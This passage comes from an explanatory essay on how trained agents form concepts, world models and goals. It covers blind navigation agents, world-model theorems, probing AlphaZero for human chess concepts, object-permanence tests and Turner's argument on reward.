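The agent has reason to represent more than this only if its opponent reacts to its choices. Suppose some opponents usually copy the agent's previous choice and others usually do the opposite. If the agent mixes its choices evenly, the opponent's heads and tails balance out, so counting them is useless. The agent has to count how often the opponent's choice matches the agent's previous one, which is information about how the opponent responds to it. If the opponent instead keeps a tally of the agent's choices and plays against the majority, the agent does best by tracking that tally. When the opponent sometimes misses a round, its tally differs from the true count, and the agent needs to represent the tally. That is close to representing a false belief, although training against a simple machine that kept a tally would produce the same representation. An experiment on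 agents' influence over their partners, covered with the other multi-agent results, tested the same idea in trained networks.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The penny-matching agent needs memory because the opponent's type is never visible. In general, the less an agent can observe, the more it has to rely on memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents without sight, hearing or touch to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and were rewarded for moving closer to the goal and reaching it.

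In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. With memory of only the current step, their success rate fell almost to zero. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of walking. The agents had learned to follow walls. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe detected from their activations whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96% accuracy.

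Guessing is an easy baseline to beat here, because two successive positions usually reveal a collision, and a probe of an untrained network might have beaten it too.

The evidence for maps is better controlled. Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw the walkable floor near the agent's route from the agent's final memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true floor plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the same route. The researchers also copied the final memory into a second blind agent at the starting point. On a measure that compares each route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, the first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never walked, and did equally well on the return journey. Memories from an untrained agent helped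 the second agent no more than blank ones.

However, the second agent had been trained to use such memories, so the transplant shows that the memory holds usable spatial information, but not that the first agent used it as a map. The memory cuts do show that the first agent relied on events hundreds of steps back.

What the agents remembered depended on the task, as expected from the merging rules. An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that never changed, memorised the shortest paths. It didn't follow walls, and it always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. Its position and goal already determined the best move, so remembering the walls it had hit wouldn't have helped. The blind agents trained in many houses tended to forget detours. When a route contained a loop, the researchers recovered the agent's past positions inside the loop less accurately than its other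 past positions. They found no convincing evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building emerges only when the task has no easier solution. If so, better senses can leave an agent with a poorer internal representation of its surroundings.

### When a capable agent must have a model

Those experiments show that a map can form. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that some agents must have a model of their environment, meaning an estimate of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Their agent receives observations and a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. They count the agent as competent if its chance of success on every such goal is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

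The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a door that opens with probability 0.7 whenever the agent pushes it. The agent can satisfy its goal in either of two ways. It can step left at the start and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or step right at the start and have it open more than $k$ times. More than six openings are likelier than not, but more than seven aren't. A perfectly competent agent will therefore step right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, and the switch reveals that the probability is about 7 in 10. An experimenter can repeat this for every transition just by setting goals and watching the first step. The error in the resulting estimate $\hat P$ is at most

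$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to 0.068 for $n = 101$ and 0.022 for $n = 1001$. So an agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. Rare transitions are an exception, because their estimated probabilities can have large relative errors.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be met on the next step, even an optimal agent's policy gives no definite information about the transition probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from trained agents that failed completely on some goals but did well on average, so the method seems to work on agents less reliable than the theorem requires.

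The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a concept of a rival, because the recovered model is a list of probabilities for moving between whole states, and such a list needn't treat the rival as one thing. A rival that learns during the game also breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities, unless the rival's memory counts as part of the state that the agent observes.

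Penny-matching falls outside the theorem too, because the opponent's type is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes notes that this result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The optimal policy in the proof wanders at random after its first step, and the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

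Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes a route that fits penny-matching better. Late in a long game, the evidence has practically settled the opponent's type, and the best possible chance of a match is 0.7. If the agent makes the wrong choice with probability $w$, its chance is $0.7 - 0.4w$, so it falls short of the best by a fraction

$$\delta = \frac{0.4\,w}{0.7} \approx 0.57\,w.$$

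An agent whose memory is in the same state against both types must choose the same way against both. Averaged over the types, $w$ is then one half and the shortfall is 29%. Any agent with a smaller average shortfall must have a memory that differs between the types. Nayebi proves general versions of this argument for hidden states, random choices and performance averaged over many tasks. One implies that an agent facing a mixture of regimes, such as our two types of opponent, needs a lasting internal variable that tracks the current regime.

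Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals. Another of the results comes closer than anything else here to predicting that agents' concepts will match. If two agents approach the best possible performance on the same tasks, and neither stores more than it needs, they must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, though they may encode them differently. But people and trained agents rarely face the same tasks, and both store plenty that they don't need.

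Earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the causal relations among everything that influences its reward. Suppose, for example, that red rivals have always been fast and blue ones slow. An agent can judge their speed by colour, but if somebody repaints them, it can act well only if it has information about what colour does and doesn't cause. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. It holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are finely tuned. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the causal model that can be recovered from it is slightly inaccurate.

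This would favour human-like concepts, since the agent that fled from red rocks failed to separate colour from speed. However, the theorem applies only where the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its reward. That includes guessing against a biased coin but excludes playing against an opponent who reacts, which is when an agent has reason to represent an opponent as more than a coin. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended, but they also warn that training by reward may not be enough to produce an agent that copes with changes such as repainting. If red and fast always went together in training, the agent can't learn from the data which one matters, so it won't cope with repainting, however much reward it would have earned by doing so.

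### Concepts as tools

Kaj Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), part of the *Concept Safety* series, applies similar reasoning to people. The series treats concepts as tools for achieving our values. Evolution couldn't give animals a fixed response to every situation, so animals evolved brains that issue rewards and learn how to get them. Suppose some action in situation $s_1$ brings a reward, and situations $s_2$ to $s_5$ each offer an action that leads to $s_1$. On Sotala's account, the learner should form a common concept that covers $s_2$ to $s_5$, and this concept should resemble its concept of $s_1$ more than its concept of a situation many steps away.

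This is looser than the formal rules. If the best action is a step left in $s_2$ and a step right in $s_3$, the two states have different action values, and an agent that merged them would get lost. But their best actions are equally good, so Sotala's argument predicts that an agent will represent the states as similar, not as identical. Sotala's example is a DeepMind agent that learned to play Space Invaders. Its network produced similar activations for screens that looked different but had about the same value. However, the network was built to output value estimates, so some arrangement by value was almost unavoidable.

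One of Sotala's human examples is American property law, which once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, without limit. Once aeroplanes made height matter, the law changed so that owners couldn't forbid flights overhead. On Sotala's reading, people redefined ownership in whatever way best served what they already valued, such as the use of their land and fast travel. If that is how human concepts develop, an agent with different rewards should draw the boundaries of its concepts differently, even in the same world.

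How far an agent's values shape its groupings in other cases is open to dispute. One could argue that the world offers only a limited number of good groupings, and that values only select among them. The penny-matching opponents do come in two types, and any agent with a reason to group them would find the same two. If their rates of playing heads were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, following the majority would still be worthwhile, but the opponents would not fall into distinct types.

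Sotala also concedes that people form some concepts without any such use for them, partly because curiosity is rewarding in itself. The evidence on how curiosity affects artificial agents is weak. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a student project, compared five agents on one platform game and mapped which parts of the screen influenced each network. Those parts covered 37.6% of the screen for the most curiosity-driven agent and 28.1% for an agent trained on the game's reward alone, but these agents also used different learning algorithms. Two other agents had similar figures, 31.5% without a curiosity reward and 33.0% with one.

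### Starting from text instead of reward

Training a network to predict text preserves different distinctions from training an agent on reward. Suppose a network learns to predict the next word in written records of penny-matching games. The chance that the next word is "heads" depends on the opponent's type, so the network needs the heads-minus-tails counter even though it earns no points for winning. If all the opponents play heads half the time but some write "heads" and others "Heads!", telling them apart also improves the network's predictions, but it wouldn't help an agent trained only on the score.

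Human writing contains far more cues that distinguish players from coins. An author describes a weighted coin and a stubborn player in different words, even if each produces heads 70% of the time. A language model can therefore distinguish players from coins before its first game. Reward alone would never have taught it this distinction in the simple version of the game.

Reward training then starts from these distinctions. Developers often include a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the text-trained model $\pi_0$. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the relative probability of two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ becomes

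$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Playing heads against an opponent known to prefer heads has an expected reward of 0.4, and playing tails has −0.4. If the text-trained model chose them equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the rewarded model will choose heads about 55 times as often as tails. Two outputs that both play heads, one with the comment "she likes heads" and the other with "the coin is weighted", earn the same reward, so the exponential is 1. If the text-trained model produced the first three times as often as the second, the rewarded model will too.

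Training on reward alone gives an agent no reason to represent a distinction that never affects reward. A language model can still have such a distinction if it learned it from text prediction, because reward training gives it no reason to lose it. However, the formula describes only the model's outputs at the ideal end point of training, and two networks with the same outputs can differ internally. Real training also changes weights that many concepts share, so it can damage a distinction that never affected reward. To find out what reward training did to a particular concept, researchers would need to run the same probes and interventions on the model before and after that training.

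## How closely machine concepts match human ones in chess and in the physical world

Chess players have a large vocabulary for describing positions, and programmers have turned much of it into exact formulas. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. If its network represents what players call "king safety", it didn't learn that from people. Because AlphaZero and human players learn the same game, chess is a good way to test whether a shared task leads to shared concepts.

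### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the network predicts the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

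In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed this network for human concepts. They treated a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a position. Some of their formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions by adding up scores for features such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

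They took positions from 100,000 recorded games between people, ran them through the network, and fitted a linear probe for every concept at every layer and at many points in training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that kept most of a probe's weights at zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2},$$

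where $c$ is the true value, $\hat c$ the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the average. If three positions have true values of −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, the score is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. Always predicting the average scores 0.

This design includes several of the baselines needed for probing: probes fitted to the raw position, probes fitted to random targets, and an untrained network, which is the first point in training. Many concepts were easier to decode from the trained network than from either the position or the untrained network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, the accuracy of the probe for Stockfish's total score passed 0.75 by the tenth of 20 layers. Its accuracy had been very low until about step 16,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts began to improve around step 32,000. A second training run gave similar results.

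One concept the probes recovered well was whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. The probe's accuracy rose through the network's layers, and McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network computes at least one move ahead, including the opponent's replies. A probe can't distinguish look-ahead from recognition of dangerous patterns, but experimenters have since used interventions to study look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.

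Other concepts were decodable only in part of the network. In well-trained versions, probe accuracy for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed them. Later layers had either discarded the information after using it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Some concepts were hard to recover anywhere in the network, and disproportionately many involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero may have no use for that count. Alternatively, information about pawns may be spread over many activations, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and the penalty discourages probes from using many activations. The low scores therefore don't show that the network lacks these concepts.

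McGrath and colleagues found it more informative to examine the largest errors of a fairly accurate probe, the one for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches deeper while the players are exchanging pieces, so its formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs' evaluations agree most of the time but differ when such a capture is available, because each was built to work with a different search.

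To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's own judgement, the researchers predicted its estimate of the result from the concept values $c$:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b).$$

When $c$ contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights $w$ settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. With broader concepts in $c$, material began to matter around step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about step 32,000. Space, which measures how much of the board a side controls, came late and had a comparatively low weight.

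These weights show that human concepts predict AlphaZero's output, but the network may not use those concepts. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure only correlation.

### Did AlphaZero learn in the same order as people?

Beginners also learn the value of the pieces first. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results, and his account fits the order in which concepts appeared in the network's weights. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that the main advance by step 64,000 was in king safety.

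Human players broadened their choice of first move over five centuries, while AlphaZero narrowed its own during training. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing among them at random gives an uncertainty of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, and always making the same move gives 0. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, the uncertainty is 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87. AlphaZero began at 4.32, and three training runs ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02. The difference is partly due to starting points, since AlphaZero began as a random network with no established opening.

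Separate runs of AlphaZero didn't always learn the same preferences either. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black can reply with a small pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin defence, which human experts long considered slightly inferior. Two of four runs came to give the Berlin probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies. If the two are equally good, reward doesn't favour either, and chance differences in training can determine which one a run prefers.

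### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that people had already put into formulas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people might lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction $v$ in the network's activations.

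They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that whatever separated the versions had probably emerged late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and various lines that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step $t$:

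$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it sets most of the entries to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros also meets the conditions as written, so something further has to rule it out.)

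Suppose the network had only two activations, and the lines were two steps long:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 6) | (2, −3) |

The direction $v = (1, 0)$ works because it gives the preferred line an advantage of 1 at the first step and 2 at the second. The direction $(0, 1)$ fails at the second step. With 16,384 activations, many directions would fit a single pair of lines by chance, so the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. They left out rejected lines that AlphaZero rated about as good as the preferred one. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

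Most of the resulting directions were not useful because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

The first filter tested whether each direction could be taught. The researchers collected positions where the direction also separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and used them as puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. It trained on some puzzles and was tested on others. Students trained on the puzzles improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

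The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted basic directions from each set of games. They kept a concept only if, for any given number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

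Neither percentage measures how far AlphaZero's concepts are from human ones. The first filter selects for concepts that can be passed on, and a candidate could fail it for reasons that have nothing to do with people. The second compares how AlphaZero's network represents two collections of positions, so a concept could pass because it concerns positions that rarely come up in human games, even if a grandmaster would understand it at once. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

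An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes an intervention, which McGrath and colleagues' work did not. The researchers found directions for named strategic themes and pushed AlphaZero's activations along them while it solved puzzles on the same themes. AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles, and the gain was largest for directions that had also done well on held-out positions. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses some concepts that people have names for, but the experiment didn't cover the new concepts.

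### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

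| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth grandmaster's second score, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it, and the 44% in the earlier version, fit 7 of 16.)

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with exploiting small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle illustrating it, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, but AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

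Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably didn't learn this concept.

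Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. A gain seven standard errors above zero would be overwhelming evidence of improvement, but the reported error looks too small. A net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero.

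The grandmaster study also had no control group, nor the comparison with random positions that was used for the student networks. Looking at a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. But their student networks give some reason to take the possibility seriously. Those taught with a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions, so the puzzles had taught them something general as well. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

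The method also searches only for linear directions with few non-zero entries, and it explains each plan by a single concept. It would therefore miss concepts that AlphaZero stores non-linearly or spreads over thousands of activations, as well as plans that depend on several concepts at once. If the concepts least like ours are also the most likely to be stored or combined in these ways, the study would have missed them.

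### Objects that go out of sight

AlphaZero's input already divides the chessboard into objects, with a separate eight-by-eight grid for each type of piece, and no piece is ever hidden. An agent that sees through a camera has to learn that a patch of colour is an object. It also has to learn that the object still exists when a wall hides it, which psychologists call object permanence. Without object permanence, an agent could hardly have a human-like concept of a rival that has gone behind a wall.

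Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested for it in a simulated three-dimensional arena where agents collect green and yellow rewards. They used three kinds of task:

- **Cups.** A reward falls into one of three walled areas. The agent has to choose which ramp to climb, and can't climb back out.
- **Holes.** The agent watches from a ramp as the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, then has to drop into the right one.
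- **Rolling.** The reward rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions, the lights go out while it is still halfway between the two sides.

Each task also had a control version in which the reward stayed visible. Using all three tasks matters because different shortcuts work on different tasks. An agent that goes to where it last saw the reward could solve the cup and hole tasks, but not the rolling task when the lights go out. Going behind the largest wall often works in the rolling task but doesn't help in the other two.

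The researchers trained five agents with PPO, a model-free algorithm, and five with Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment. The agents differed in which tasks they had practised. The researchers compared them with 30 children aged four to seven, agents that moved at random, and a hand-written program that approached visible rewards and walked round walls but had no memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each passed, for a selection of the agents.

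| | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Holes: visible / hidden | Rolling: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Program without memory | 99 | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic and visible tasks | 18 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer, also trained on some hidden tasks | 11 | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 75 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
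| Random agents | 34 | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |

Hiding the reward made no significant difference to the children's performance. The first Dreamer agent in the table did as well as the children with visible holes but almost always failed with hidden ones. It seems to lack the concept of object permanence, but it had practised the visible tasks and never the hidden ones, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the drop. The second Dreamer agent did about equally well on the visible and hidden versions of the rolling task. However, the program without memory passed twice as many of the hidden versions, so this agent's score is not evidence of object permanence.

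Most of the other agents also failed when the reward was in plain view, so their results are little evidence for or against object permanence. Several did worse than random on the basic tasks they had trained on, apparently because later training had damaged what they learned first. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, at least with these settings and training tasks. They didn't probe the networks, so an agent might have retained a hidden reward's position and failed to act on it.

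Low scores on such tasks don't always mean the concept is absent. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which used a broader set of tests in the same arena, even children aged six to ten struggled with the level for object permanence and working memory, though children that age know that hidden things still exist.

Neural networks can learn something like object permanence if their design helps. *Loci-Looped*, a video predictor that receives no reward, was introduced in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023). It learned from video to keep predicting the path of an object that had gone out of sight. This ability suffered when the researchers removed the inner loop they had built for it, or the network's control over that loop. Researchers are still studying how best to train such an ability, a recent example being *Training Object Permanence in World Models*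 (2026).

### Reasons to expect the same concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the subject of his *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is the best-known argument that machines will come to share many of our concepts. A ball consists of an enormous number of atoms, but a few quantities, such as its position, speed and size, summarize almost everything about it that matters to someone across the room. Wentworth proposes that most of the world can be summarized this way, that human concepts largely correspond to such summaries, and that many different kinds of learner will discover the same ones.

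*Producing similar AI-human concept spaces* (Sotala, 2015) discusses a related hypothesis that, for a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which learners will tend to find. A commenter, jacob_cannell, went further and argued that this follows from the idea of optimality, because fewer solutions remain as learners approach the optimum. Sotala replied that a match with people needs two more assumptions: the same organisation must be best for both brain cells and digital computers, and the human brain must have come close to it. He thought the first was probably false if taken literally, and that the second would depend on the subject matter. People combine sight and touch almost as well as statistical theory allows, but evolution has had little time to prepare the brain for abstract mathematics.

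There is some direct evidence of convergence. Cannell's example was that the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex and the first layer of many artificial vision systems both break images into similar small striped patterns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared which images or captions different networks treat as similar. More capable vision networks agreed more with each other, and better language models agreed more with vision networks, though the agreement was far from complete. Those networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, so people may be the source of some of the agreement.

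AlphaZero avoids that problem because it never saw a human game, which makes its results the most important chess evidence here. Researchers could read material, king safety and mobility from the representations it developed, and it valued the pieces much as people do. This supports a modest version of the convergence argument, in which learners with the same objects, rules and aim arrive at many of the same summaries. It doesn't support the claim that learners will divide the physical world into the same objects, because AlphaZero was given the pieces and didn't have to learn to identify them.

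### Reasons to expect different ones

Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why AlphaZero plays unlike a person even when the ideas behind its moves are familiar. It trained against itself, so it had no reason to prepare for a weaker opponent. Human players often complicate a drawn position, hoping their opponent will make a mistake, so the concept of "a position my opponent will find difficult" is useful to them. It would have helped AlphaZero very little. People also tend to simplify once they are ahead, because they get tired and run short of time, whereas AlphaZero has no reason to win quickly. And it can calculate enough to defend positions that a person would avoid as too risky.

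These differences in reward and capacity affected which concepts AlphaZero applied and how much weight it gave them. The grandmasters recognised most of the elements of its plans but were surprised by the combinations, such as advancing a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. So the chess results count against the strongest form of the alien-concepts worry, that a machine trained without human data would use concepts we couldn't follow at all. They are consistent with a weaker form, in which a machine has most of our concepts but draws unfamiliar conclusions from them.

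Differences between human and machine senses may matter more outside chess. People learn about solid objects by handling them as well as by looking at them. An agent with only a camera image might do well with a concept of "visible thing", which would match our concept of an object until the object was hidden, for example by rolling behind a wall.

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of failure model splintering, in *Model splintering* (2020). A concept works well within one model of the world because the features that define it occur together. It splinters when the world changes, or the agent learns a better model, and those features no longer occur together. The old concept then doesn't determine how to classify the new cases. Ownership of the air above one's land splintered when aeroplanes arrived, and people resolved the question by asking what ownership was for. An agent that had learned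 only the old pattern would not know what ownership was for, and could extend the concept in a way nobody wanted.

A high score on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on new positions, but all of these came from human games, where the features of good and bad positions occur in their usual combinations. The misjudged queen captures show that two notions of a good position can agree across a large collection of games and still differ in one type of position. Nobody has yet tested whether AlphaZero's version of king safety matches ours in positions that no sensible player would reach.

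### Making concepts match, and how closely they need to

Sotala proposed making the match part of the training. Researchers would record people's brain activity as they think about various things, and train a classifier to identify the concept from the recording. They would then train the AI to predict those concepts, with the constraint that the same classifier must also be able to identify them from the AI's internal representation. The AI would have to arrange its concepts as people do, beyond any similarity that came from the data alone.

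Splintering is also a problem for this plan, because the classifier can enforce agreement only on the concepts and cases that people were recorded thinking about. Two representations that agree on all of those could still differ elsewhere. Sotala pointed out a further difficulty when Cannell suggested training a language module to describe an AI's thoughts. If the AI keeps learning, its model of the world changes and the module needs retraining, but no one knows for certain what the new concepts mean, so there are no reliable labels to retrain it with.

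The match may not need to be very close. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for an AI. The first is that its motivations are so close to ours that the world would turn out well if a vastly more capable AI pursued them without restraint. The second is that it behaves safely, and in particular doesn't try to seize power, in the situations it actually encounters. An AI could meet the second standard even if its motivations were strange to humans.

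On that view, an AI's concepts of permission or harm would only have to match ours where a mistake would be catastrophic, and could differ in many other places. But those may be the unfamiliar cases where concepts splinter. We can't learn much about this from AlphaZero, because its concepts only had to serve one fixed aim, winning at chess.

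## Goals and plans inside trained agents

Someone who says that AlphaZero wants to win at chess could mean that training rewarded wins, that something in the network represents winning and guides its moves, or only that people can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to win. For AlphaZero these roughly coincide, because its designers built the network to estimate the result and the search to follow that estimate. In other agents, the training reward, the goal the agent represents and the goal an observer ascribes to it can differ.

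Suppose the grid agent earned points for food, and the food always appeared in the top-right corner during training. The agent may represent only the corner. An observer who had watched every game could say that it likes food, likes the corner or dislikes the bottom left.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended ascribing goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this by computing the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe assumptions under which behavioural experiments could identify a goal: the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly, and the observer can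 redesign its environment at will. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

### Whether an agent pursues its reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that people confuse what reward does in training with what the trained agent is after. The simplest method of training by reward changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

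$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change, $G_t$ is the reward that followed, and the last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Reward enters only as a multiplier. The network doesn't need to receive it as an input, and after training nobody needs to compute it. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the network is processing trash and cans at the time, so those are the computations that grow stronger.

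The reward does little to specify what an agent learns to seek, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose an agent steps right with probability $p = \sigma(w_f x_f + w_c x_c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $x_f$ is 1 if there is food on the right, and $x_c$ is 1 if the corner is on the right. In training both are always 1. If both weights start at 0, then $p = 0.5$, and with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ a rewarded step right adds $0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.05$ to each weight. Both weights grow equally throughout training, so the trained agent is equally drawn to food and to the corner.

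Turner's argument also covers agents that could take control of their own reward. If a switch on the grid set the score to a million, an agent that never pressed it would never get an update for pressing it. An agent that understood the switch might even avoid it, much as people avoid addictive drugs they expect to find very rewarding.

One reply is that the formula describes only some methods. An agent that plans with a learned model of reward compares actions by the reward it predicts, so it literally pursues predicted reward. But when the prediction differs from the real reward, the agent still follows the prediction.

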